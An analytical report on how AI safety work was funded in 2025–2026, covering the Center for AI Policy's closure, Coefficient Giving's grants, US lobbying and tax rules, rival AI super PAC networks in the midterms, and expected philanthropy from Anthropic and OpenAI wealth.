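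CAIP's closure is therefore poor evidence that funders abandoned advocacy in general. Politics may still have been the deciding factor. A funder with doubts about a group's management might support it while Congress seems likely to act, and drop it when a law becomes less likely. One person who left CAIP cited lower hopes of passing major legislation as a reason, so this pessimism wasn't limited to donors.

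### Should more money go to advocates?

Green-Lowe thinks AI safety funders have long preferred research to advocacy, regardless of the political climate. He counted about 200 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 56 advocates, using public staff lists and LinkedIn profiles. He argues that research only changes the law if somebody persuades lawmakers to act on it, so each extra researcher adds little when so few people do the persuading. He also counted roughly four people with research backgrounds for every political expert on the main funders' staff, and suspects that these staff favour the kind of work they understand.

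The count of advocates is rough because it relies on job titles, and many researchers also brief officials. But the funding seems even more lopsided. The former CAIP employee guesses that about 2.5% of AI safety funding pays for direct advocacy, with a plausible range of 1–15%. That would be $20 million of an assumed $800 million a year. The main funders' 2025 total was closer to $525 million, which would put direct advocacy at about $13 million. These sums are compatible with the $140 million from Coefficient Giving's policy team, because most policy money goes to think tanks, fellowships and research.

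Green-Lowe's best example of a missed opportunity is the spring of 2023, when Congress was worried about AI but the AI safety movement had no detailed bill to offer and few contacts to promote one. He also mentions a modest 2024 bill that would have spent $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. CAIP was the only organisation listed as a supporter.

Defenders of the funders reply that bad research usually just wastes money, while clumsy lobbying can turn a party against AI safety or lock in a harmful law. The former employee agrees that this justifies a higher standard, but thinks funders set it so high that hardly any group can meet it. Whether AI becomes a partisan issue depends partly on things safety advocates don't control, so keeping them out of Washington offers limited protection.

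A critic defended research as a way to filter out bad ideas before anyone lobbies for them. Green-Lowe was comfortable with the field proposing five or ten times as many ideas as it turns into draft laws, but he objected to spending five or ten times as much time on proposals as on drafting, since having an idea should be much quicker than drafting a law.

Another commenter warned small donors to be careful with a group that every large funder has rejected, because funders often know things they can't publish and have little to gain from criticising an applicant in public. This advice is sensible if the funders reached their opinions independently. But some told Green-Lowe they were relying on third parties, so eight refusals may reflect the views of far fewer than eight people.

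Muehlhauser argued in another post that most concrete progress on AI risk comes from people who work behind the scenes for years, and that public argument is necessary but only a small part of the job. This is a weak objection to CAIP, because its main activity was private meetings. In the same post he called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, which sounds similar to Green-Lowe's case for advocacy.

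Green-Lowe wanted CAIP to have a bill and contacts ready for a crisis, and never expected a law in 2025. The attack on Hugging Face came 14 months after his appeal. Nobody can know whether CAIP would have made good use of the attack, but keeping the group going until then would have cost less than $2 million.

### A separate team for US policy

Coefficient Giving has since invested more in Washington. On 9 July 2026 it announced Caleb Watney as its new head of public policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney oversees the organisation's work on economic growth and took over US AI policy from Muehlhauser, whose team now concentrates on AI governance and international policy. The attack on Hugging Face began two days after the announcement, so it can't have prompted the new team.

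Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a non-partisan think tank that promotes faster scientific and industrial progress. He had previously worked at a think tank close to centrist Democrats and at two that favour free markets. This background probably makes him easier for the current administration to talk to than someone known mainly for warning about extinction. Coefficient Giving was an early funder of the Institute for Progress, so its new policy head came from one of its own grantees.

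Coefficient Giving's job advertisement for the new team, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, says each grantmaker will probably allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving is looking for people who can build support in both parties that "survives changes in power". Watney says he wants well-tested ideas to be available when officials need them.

Politics has clearly shaped this plan. After an election that went badly for AI safety laws, Coefficient Giving chose to stay involved in Washington but depend less on who wins the next election. The team wants people who know Washington well, which partly addresses Green-Lowe's complaint. But its stated aims are about institutions and coalitions, and it may have little interest in a group like CAIP that pushes for one ambitious law.

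### Can government money take over?

Private donors could safely leave some AI safety work to governments if governments paid for it. But in the US, the Trump administration tried to cut billions of dollars of public research money from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, partly by capping what they pay towards universities' buildings, maintenance and staff. Attorneys general from 22 states sued in response. The cuts weren't aimed at AI safety, but they made it harder for university researchers to do without private donors.

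The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is too small to replace a major donor. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. That figure predates the reported job cuts and equals about 3% of Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2025. The money paid mainly for the government's own testing and standards work, so an independent group that lost its main donor couldn't have expected much of it.

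The UK offers a better substitute. Its AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that had more than £27 million by February 2026. According to Business Today, OpenAI contributed $7.5 million of that, about a fifth. OpenAI says its contribution doesn't affect which projects the institute chooses.

The Alignment Project typically gives projects between £50,000 and £1 million. That is enough for a professor with a few students, but Coefficient Giving will give Redwood Research about as much in one year as the Alignment Project's entire fund contains. The Alignment Project also won't help groups that lobby or criticise governments. It can replace some private funding for academic research, but very little of the private funding for other work.

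The project covers subjects like game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, and much of this research may take years to produce anything useful. The UK government had changed "safety" to "security" in the institute's name, but the institute later funded some of the most long-term work in the field.

### How much of the change was political?

Coefficient Giving's grants for biosecurity are a useful comparison, because they didn't depend on the same political arguments as grants for AI.

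| Cause | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by late summer |

The organisation's funding for AI and biosecurity roughly doubled in 2025 and more than doubled again in 2026. It says it is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare this year. Because causes with such different politics are growing together, the most likely reasons are ones they share, such as faster procedures and more money. Press estimates of Moskovitz's personal fortune have risen from $6.8 billion in 2022 to about $11 billion. AI progress probably explains why AI funding grew fastest in 2026, and it may have increased biosecurity funding too, since better AI could make it easier to create a dangerous virus.

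There is no sign of the fall that the claim predicts, and technical research gained ground while officials were least receptive. Politics may still have affected the total. Coefficient Giving might have given even more in 2025 if Congress had been eager to act, or less if a friendly government had been paying for more of the work itself.

The evidence that politics affected funding is stronger within policy work. Good Ventures became open to funding more conservative groups, Coefficient Giving built a team to work with both parties, and at least one funder told CAIP that political work no longer seemed worth funding. Of these examples, only CAIP's involves a group losing money because funders had become pessimistic about politics. CAIP's annual budget was $1.6 million, less than 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI that year.

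## Paying for lobbying and elections

A private foundation can't pay for lobbying, which was the main work of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), or for campaign advertisements. Rich individuals can pay for both, and in 2026 they did. One network of political groups spent at least $54 million on the midterm elections to keep AI regulation light. A rival network that wants stricter rules says it spent more than $63 million. Journalists, politicians and one AI company have put pressure on AI safety groups and their funders, but there is little evidence so far that this has changed AI safety grants.

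### What each kind of organisation may pay for

The IRS, the US tax authority, defines lobbying as asking lawmakers to support or oppose a specific law, or asking the public to contact them about it. A paper that examines a bill fully and fairly usually counts as research rather than lobbying, even if it reaches a firm conclusion, as long as it doesn't urge readers to contact lawmakers.

Private foundations face the strictest rules. A foundation that pays for lobbying or campaign work owes a tax of 20% of the amount spent, and a further 100% if it doesn't correct the mistake. It can give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. If it funds a single project, its grant can't exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. For a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000.

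Public charities may do a limited amount of lobbying. Most can choose a formula that limits their lobbying spending to 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable work each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a cap of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying. A charity that spends $17 million reaches the cap, and larger charities have the same limit. No charity may support or oppose a candidate.

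A 501(c)(4) organisation has no such cap on lobbying and can also work on elections if that isn't most of what it does, as Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains. It usually doesn't have to name its donors.

A super PAC is a political committee that can take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend them on advertisements for or against candidates. It can't give money to candidates or plan its advertisements with them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates money in federal elections, requires a super PAC to name every donor who gives it more than $200 in a year.

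### Three ways to spend a dollar

Suppose a donor wants to help pass an AI safety law. She could give a dollar to her private foundation, which grants it to a think tank for a paper on how to audit AI systems. Since the start of 2026, deducting the gift saves a top-rate taxpayer at most 35 cents in federal income tax, so the dollar of research costs her at least 65 cents. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) put the largest possible saving at 73 cents, a figure that presumably includes savings on capital gains and estate taxes.

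A donor who wants someone to visit a senator's office and ask for a vote can give to a 501(c)(4) organisation, but she can't deduct the gift from her taxes. Because gifts for research are deductible, she could have given about $1.54 to research for the same after-tax cost as each dollar she gives to lobbying.

A campaign advertisement also costs her the full dollar, this time through a super PAC.

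| What the dollar buys | Route | Cost after income tax | Is her name public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy paper | Private foundation, then a public charity | At least 65 cents | Usually, in the foundation's tax return |
| Lobbying visit | 501(c)(4) organisation | $1 | Usually not |
| Campaign advertisement | Super PAC | $1 | Yes, if she gives over $200 |

A donor can avoid the public disclosure shown in the last row of the table by giving to a 501(c)(4) organisation that later gives to a super PAC. The super PAC then reports the organisation's name, and voters may never learn the donor's.

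### What a large foundation can't do

These rules depend on who holds the money. The roughly $10 billion already in Good Ventures can't pay for CAIP's kind of lobbying, even if everyone at Coefficient Giving thinks it is the best use of the next dollar. Moskovitz and Tuna could pay for it from their personal fortune, and one of the organisations that award the grants Coefficient Giving recommends is a 501(c)(4). But they couldn't deduct the money from their taxes, and they would have to want to be involved. Other donors face the same choice before they give to a foundation, because they can't take the money back out when a political opportunity appears.

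For the 2026 elections, the FEC let one person give a federal candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Foundations, charities and companies could not give to candidates at all. A billionaire could therefore give a candidate no more than a well-paid engineer could, and raising $1 million from individuals for a primary took at least 286 donors. Money given to a candidate is also more useful than the same amount given to a super PAC, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates shortly before an election and the candidate controls the message.

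Astral Codex Ten wrote in September 2026 that large funders had covered most of the obvious opportunities in AI safety, but that some partisan groups and especially candidates couldn't take certain institutional money and needed small donors. A conservative group is in a similar position if it would lose its credibility by taking a famous Democrat's money, even if the gift is legal.

Small donors have given almost nothing to the AI super PACs. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists no gifts below the reporting threshold in the last months of 2025. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows $550 in such gifts, out of $4.9 million, in the first half of 2026.

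### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants a single set of light national AI rules that would override state laws. Its lead super PAC received $50.1 million by the end of that year. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave $12.5 million each, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The search company Perplexity gave the remaining $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026. This brought each man's total to $25 million, the same as the Brockmans' combined total, and together these gifts made up nearly all the money.

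Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its lead super PAC raised $3.4 million between April and June 2026, almost all of it from eight people who worked at AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave $1 million. The super PAC is a small part of the network, and most of the campaign money came from Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation.

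Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. The table compares the two networks after the November elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Widest count of spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (its own figure) |
| Campaign spending reported to the FEC | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest single race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |
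| Supported candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The first and last rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The FEC figure for Leading the Future comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The FEC figure for Public First is the sum of the totals for its Democratic and Republican arms, from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

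The wider counts probably include state elections, running costs and issue advertisements that don't ask for a vote. We can't check this for Public First, because its two arms reported less than half of the $63 million as campaign spending.

Leading the Future has also claimed to have raised more than its filings show. NOTUS (2026) reports that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, counting money raised by its non-profits. The lead super PAC reported only $50.3 million for that period, including interest. The rest may have been pledges, or gifts to a non-profit that doesn't have to report them.

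### How much the public can trace

Public First's two arms had raised about $29 million by the end of September, about $23 million of which came from Public First Action. Anthropic has disclosed a $20 million gift to Public First Action, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, but the group's other donors aren't public. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money couldn't pay for election work. If Public First Action complied, other donors, most of them unknown, paid for the campaigns. Anthropic's gift could still have helped indirectly by covering other costs and leaving more of the unrestricted money for elections.

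In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, filed a disclosure complaint asking the FEC to investigate the Democratic and Republican arms of the Leading the Future network. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses them of paying suppliers through shell companies to hide how they spent their money. The allegation concerns who received the money, since the arms did report their donors.

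An organisation can also attract attention without spending much. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their loyalty to President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to support. Transformer found no record that the group had spent money on federal elections. The group's visible work was mostly videos and social media posts.

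### What the money achieved

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, on which the two networks spent about $23 million. Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, lost. Leading the Future had opposed him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

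The victory also cost Leading the Future donations. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again.

Both networks then spent much less on the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent the most in the general election on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. It spent between $4.1 million and $5.2 million, depending on the count, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

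How often the networks' candidates win is a poor guide to the networks' influence. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at 12 competitive races in which AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money, and found that the side they backed lost nine. Candidates backed by Public First won more than half of their races, but more than half of the group's reported campaign spending went to Bores.

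Public First helped to elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote AI laws in their states. That may matter more than the total number of races won, because a few members of Congress who know the subject can shape a bill. The winners backed by Leading the Future may be less dependable. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI regulation.

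But Leading the Future has the easier task. A bill must pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, and opponents can stop it at any of these steps. The network still has just over $20 million.

Public First's $63 million is small beside the roughly $1.7 billion that philanthropists may give to AI safety in 2026. But it is nearly five times the earlier rough estimate of $13 million for direct advocacy in 2025, though the two sums cover different activities. Donors have therefore shifted their mix of funding towards politics through super PAC gifts, which aren't grants and don't appear in grant totals. The network started when Washington was unreceptive to safety laws, and its founders were reacting to their opponents' money, so hostile politics can attract funding for advocacy as well as discourage it.

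### Could too much money backfire?

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht warned in July 2026 that a rush of political money could harm AI safety. He expected many AI company employees to become rich when their companies went public, and to find only a handful of advocacy groups ready to use their money. Those groups mostly follow the same strategy. Giving them too much would make enemies and arouse suspicion, while holding back would waste an opportunity. He wanted donors to build a wider range of groups before the money arrived.

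His main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented in the House in June. It would have turned the strongest state rules for advanced AI into federal law and given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group with ties to Public First, ran advertisements attacking Trahan over the loss of state powers and left out the safety provisions.

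Leicht accepts that safety groups had reasons for this. They thought that public concern would bring a better offer later, and they had allies, such as labour unions and child safety campaigners, who would never accept this trade. But he thinks other politicians learned from the attack that proposing a compromise on AI safety is dangerous. He admits that he liked the draft and that it almost certainly wouldn't have passed anyway. He gives no example of a politician deterred by the advertisements, so this part of his argument is plausible but unproven.

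His claim that there are few groups is better supported. Other groups also spent money on candidates who favoured regulation. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organisation, spent $6.5 million, according to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. White lists two smaller groups that spent about $1 million and $0.6 million on single races. With Public First's reported $26.4 million included, the concentration index is about 0.62, equivalent to 1.6 equal-sized groups. That is about as concentrated as AI safety philanthropy was in 2025, though the list of smaller groups is probably incomplete.

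The election gives mixed evidence about a backlash. Leading the Future's attack on Bores shows that conspicuous spending can anger people and drive away donors. But voters were mostly angry with the AI industry, and two-thirds said in an exit poll that AI would do more harm than good. Safety groups can probably spend more openly than Leading the Future without offending voters, unless voters notice how much of the groups' money comes from people who work in AI.

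The safety groups' decision to wait for a better deal also looks more reasonable than it did in July. The attack on Hugging Face came soon afterwards, and Democrats then won the House. But a better deal may not follow, because President Trump still opposes regulation and a bill would need Republican votes in the Senate.

People who favour spending quickly reply that opponents won't wait, and that if AI transforms society within a few years, a group that needs three years to earn trust may be too late. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's former director, thinks the movement missed a chance in 2023 because it wasn't ready. Maddie Kriger of Tomorrow Together told Riccardi that there could be more and worse AI incidents in the next year and that her organisation wanted to be ready for them.

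These are good reasons to spend soon, but they don't show that the money should go to the same few groups. The $15 million that Public First spent on Bores would have covered CAIP's budget for more than nine years. Several new groups, including some that Republicans trust, could have started with that sum, and they would still exist after the primary. They might also have failed, as CAIP did, and nobody knew in advance that Bores would lose. Leicht's advice to start such groups early seems right even if he is wrong about the backlash.

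Tomorrow Together's founders want Democrats to become the party that voters trust to regulate AI, which is the kind of outcome Leicht hopes to avoid. Their plan could produce a law if Democrats win the presidency and Congress in 2028, but it would make Republican support harder to get before then. At the same conference, the data analyst David Shor said that voters in both parties want regulation, so the issue doesn't have to divide them.

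### Critics of donor-funded policy work

Critics were attacking the field's funding well before the super PACs existed. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer officials towards distant risks and towards rules that suited the largest AI companies. The arrangement was legal, and donors have long paid for similar fellowships in science, but few voters would know who was funding their senator's advisers.

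Officials soon raised related complaints. In December 2023 leaders of both parties on the House science committee questioned how the National Institute of Standards and Technology would choose outside groups for AI safety research, and criticised the quality of some of the field's research. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to look into whether a British research group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Washington Examiner was still writing about donor influence in 2026.

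This criticism doesn't seem to have made the main funder retreat. In October 2025 it was still promoting grantees including RAND, which had also come under scrutiny for its links to Open Philanthropy and its work on President Biden's AI order. The criticism may have had subtler effects, such as making congressional offices more reluctant to accept a fellow.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. At the time it was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to become a more conventional company. The recipients included Encode, which had supported Musk's side on one issue in the case and campaigned for a California AI safety law, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog.

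OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was secretly coordinating or funding its critics, which is a fair question in a lawsuit against a rival. But Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had also asked for his private messages about the California law, which had little to do with Musk's claims. Both groups denied that Musk funded them, and a senior OpenAI employee publicly questioned the tactic.

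The groups needed time and legal help to reply to the subpoenas, and a group with two or three staff could lose months of work. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers refused to cover his organisation after the subpoenas. Some donors might also avoid groups whose records could end up in court, but no donor has publicly cited the subpoenas as the reason for refusing a grant.

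### Federal pressure on foundations

The most expensive federal threat to a foundation like Good Ventures was a proposed tax increase. Private foundations pay a 1.39% tax on their investment income. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have raised the rate to 10% for foundations with at least $5 billion in assets. If a foundation with $10 billion earned 7%, or $700 million, its tax would have risen from about $10 million to $70 million. The extra $60 million is about as much as Longview gave away in 2025. The Senate removed the increase before the bill became law.

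The risk of investigation is harder to quantify. In September 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to investigate people and organisations that fund political violence. The New York Times reported that a senior Justice Department official had told prosecutors to plan investigations of the Open Society Foundations, which were founded by George Soros and support many liberal causes. The foundations denied funding violence. Neither the order nor the report concerned AI safety, but other large donors could reasonably wonder whether they might be investigated too.

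Collins and colleagues argue that many of the largest US donors have responded by keeping quiet or changing their missions to protect themselves. Collins and colleagues have a stake in this conclusion because they campaign for tighter rules on wealthy donors. They cite a survey in which 69% of non-profits reported cuts in public or private funding in 2025, but the largest funder of AI safety more than doubled its commitments that year.

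The best evidence that fear has affected AI safety grants is still Moskovitz's 2024 comment about the strain of possible retribution, which he made before Trump returned to office. If a funder has since turned down a controversial policy group for the same reason, outsiders probably wouldn't know.

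## Money from AI companies and their staff

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away a large part of their shares. The OpenAI Foundation holds roughly $167 billion. One per cent of these sums would be several times what AI safety philanthropists gave in 2025. But most of the money is still in shares, and the OpenAI Foundation has announced much more funding for health and jobs than for AI safety. If safety groups do receive this money, they will depend more on the value of the companies they are supposed to scrutinise.

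### From a pledge to a grant

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV values this at $112 billion at the listing price. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the prospectus lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each founder, or about 1.7 billion in total. The $112 billion figure therefore implies a price of roughly $82 a share, and every $10 drop in that price would reduce the pledge's value by about $14 billion.

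The founders still own these shares, and they could change their minds. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Anthropic also plans a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation. In October the plan still needed shareholders' approval, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. The board could later add 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value.

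Staff are the third source. About half of them give shares through a scheme in which Anthropic matches their gifts, and for early employees the match was three shares for every one they gave. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good" in total, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The founders' pledge is about 7.5% of the company. If the 20% includes that pledge and the 5% fund, staff gifts and the company's matching shares make up the other 7.5%, or a little over $110 billion.

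Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, but some got cash earlier. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The company was then worth $61.5 billion.

Suppose Priya, an early employee, has promised $5 million of shares and Anthropic adds three for every one she gives, making the total $20 million. She has to wait until spring, and if the share price has halved by then, $10 million goes into her donor-advised fund, which she can take decades to spend. If she recommends grants worth a tenth of the fund each year, and a fifth of that money goes to AI safety, the field gets $200,000 in the first year, or 1% of the original $20 million.

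| Source | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | Pledged, but the founders still own the shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion | Planned; Anthropic will own the fund |
| Anthropic staff and matching shares | Perhaps $110 billion | Many staff can't sell or give most of their shares until spring |
| OpenAI Foundation's holdings | $167 billion | The foundation owns them |
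| OpenAI Foundation's approved grants | $1 billion | Committed, with several hundred million dollars paid |

### How much the OpenAI Foundation gives to AI safety

The OpenAI Foundation already owns about 26% of OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

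The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the foundation's tax filing, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026. It has kept its March promise early if we count money committed, but not yet if we count only money paid out. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of its holdings.

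The foundation has published no total for AI safety, but its announcements show where much of the money is going.

| Programme | Amount announced |
|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million |
| AI resilience | Over $130 million |
| Public health data | Over $125 million |
| First grants for life sciences | $100 million |
| Community non-profits, 2026 round | $50 million |
| Total | About $655 million |

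The jobs figure includes projects the foundation will run itself. It comes from The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*, which relays a Reuters report. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the health data grants, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) covers the community grants.

Model safety is one of the four parts of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme. The foundation says this part will support independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting safety problems. If the four parts got equal amounts, model safety would get about $33 million. Adding biosecurity and cybersecurity, which also aim to reduce severe harm from AI, would bring the total to about $98 million.

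Both figures are well below the $250 million estimated earlier for 2026. The foundation would reach that amount only by counting the whole resilience programme as AI safety and adding about a third of the roughly $345 million it hasn't itemised. About $100 million seems more likely for now.

The share for AI safety could rise. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. The foundation has also committed $25 billion to AI resilience and health, but WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* notes that it gave no time frame. Spread over 25 years, the commitment would come to $1 billion a year, which is no more than the foundation already gives.

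### Forecasts of $20 billion to $40 billion a year

Several forecasts suggest that AI wealth will add tens of billions of dollars a year to philanthropy across all causes. The Economist's figure is $20.5 billion. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated at least $37 billion in May 2026. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said about $40 billion in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

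The two higher forecasts are the same estimate. Ransohoff expected the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create $370 billion in philanthropic assets and assumed donors would spend 10% of them a year. Berger was describing that annual spending, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would still be less than a tenth of all US philanthropy.

The estimate of assets looks reasonable. The founders' pledge, Anthropic's planned fund and the OpenAI Foundation's holdings come to about $354 billion before counting any staff. The 10% rate is much more doubtful. The OpenAI Foundation is committing less than 1% of its holdings a year, and US law requires most private foundations to pay out only about 5%. Spending 5.5% of $370 billion would come to roughly The Economist's figure.

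Donors may spend faster this time. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, which offers donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff, says that people working in AI can see its effects and are already giving. Donors who expect AI to transform society within a few years also have little reason to build a foundation that lasts a century. But Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, warned that spending philanthropic money is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

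AI safety's share is even less certain. These are some of the possibilities if the assets do reach $370 billion:

| Yearly spending | Share for AI safety | AI safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of assets | 50%, about Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 | $18.5 billion |
| 10% of assets | 5%, about the OpenAI Foundation's if its resilience money is split equally | $1.9 billion |
| 0.6% of assets | 5% | $0.1 billion |

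The amount in the first row is more than ten times what the field expects from all its donors in 2026, and AI safety groups couldn't spend that much well any time soon. The field would hardly notice the amount in the last row. A safety organisation can therefore learn very little about its own prospects from a forecast of total giving.

Funders and charities in other fields are also preparing for the money. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion in July because it expected much more funding for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been stocking up on mobile phones so it can reach more people. Animal charities expect new donors too.

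Anthropic's own fund may do little for outside safety research. According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, the company says it will keep its safety and interpretability research in-house. It suggests using the fund for large gifts to non-profits or direct payments to particular groups of people, and gives AI's effect on jobs as an example.

### If AI companies lose most of their value

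Some of the field's donors already have money in AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A fall in Anthropic's value would leave all of these donors with less money to give, even though they appear as separate funders.

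Suppose the field has an annual budget of $1.7 billion, and 70% of it ($1.19 billion) depends on the value of AI companies. If those companies lose 80% of their value and donors cut their giving in proportion, that part shrinks to $0.24 billion. The other $0.51 billion is unaffected, so about $0.75 billion remains.

Nobody knows the true share, and a crash could be milder. The remaining budget varies a lot with both:

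| Share of the budget that depends on AI companies | Values fall 50% | Values fall 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.45 billion | $1.29 billion |
| 50% | $1.28 billion | $1.02 billion |
| 70% | $1.11 billion | $0.75 billion |

An 80% fall would be extreme, but Meta's shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022 before recovering.

Even in the table's worst case, funding would exceed the field's 2025 total. Organisations that had hired staff based on a $1.7 billion budget would still struggle, because more than half the money would be gone and every other group would be looking for a replacement at the same time. When FTX collapsed, other large donors could still help some of its grantees, but in a crash of AI shares, many of those donors would be cutting back too.

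The concentration index doesn't measure this risk. If five funders each gave $340 million, the index would be 0.2, or five effective funders. If all five had 70% of their budgets in AI shares and those shares fell 80%, each would have about $150 million left, but the index would still be 0.2.

Donors can cut their grants more slowly than their wealth falls. A donor with $10 billion who gives $500 million a year could keep giving that much after losing 80% of their wealth, but the remaining $2 billion would last only about four years. Existing multi-year commitments would also slow the drop in funding, provided the money is in cash or the funder has other assets.

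The cause of the crash also matters. If AI shares collapsed because the technology had stopped improving, the world might need less safety work. If they fell because borrowing had become more expensive, the fall would be little evidence of how dangerous AI is. If they fell after a serious AI accident, the need for independent researchers would rise just as their donors' money disappeared. Stan describes independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies as "becoming a derivative" of those companies' valuations, which would do the most damage after an accident.

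Austin Chen, a co-founder of the regranting platform Manifund, was asking questions about such a crash in October 2026, a month before Anthropic listed. Donors can guard against one by selling their shares as soon as they can and holding the money in something else. US donors who give their shares to a donor-advised fund usually avoid the capital gains tax on selling them. Selling early means the charity misses any further rise, so a donor who thinks Anthropic will double in value may feel that waiting helps charity. But a group with 30 staff to pay would be hurt more by losing half its budget than it would be helped by having the budget doubled.

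### Who pays for the investigation

OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the Hugging Face attack. Redwood gets most of its known funding from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are a couple who had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. The couple transferred their shares to a non-profit, so they can't personally gain from a report that embarrasses OpenAI. But the non-profit would have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

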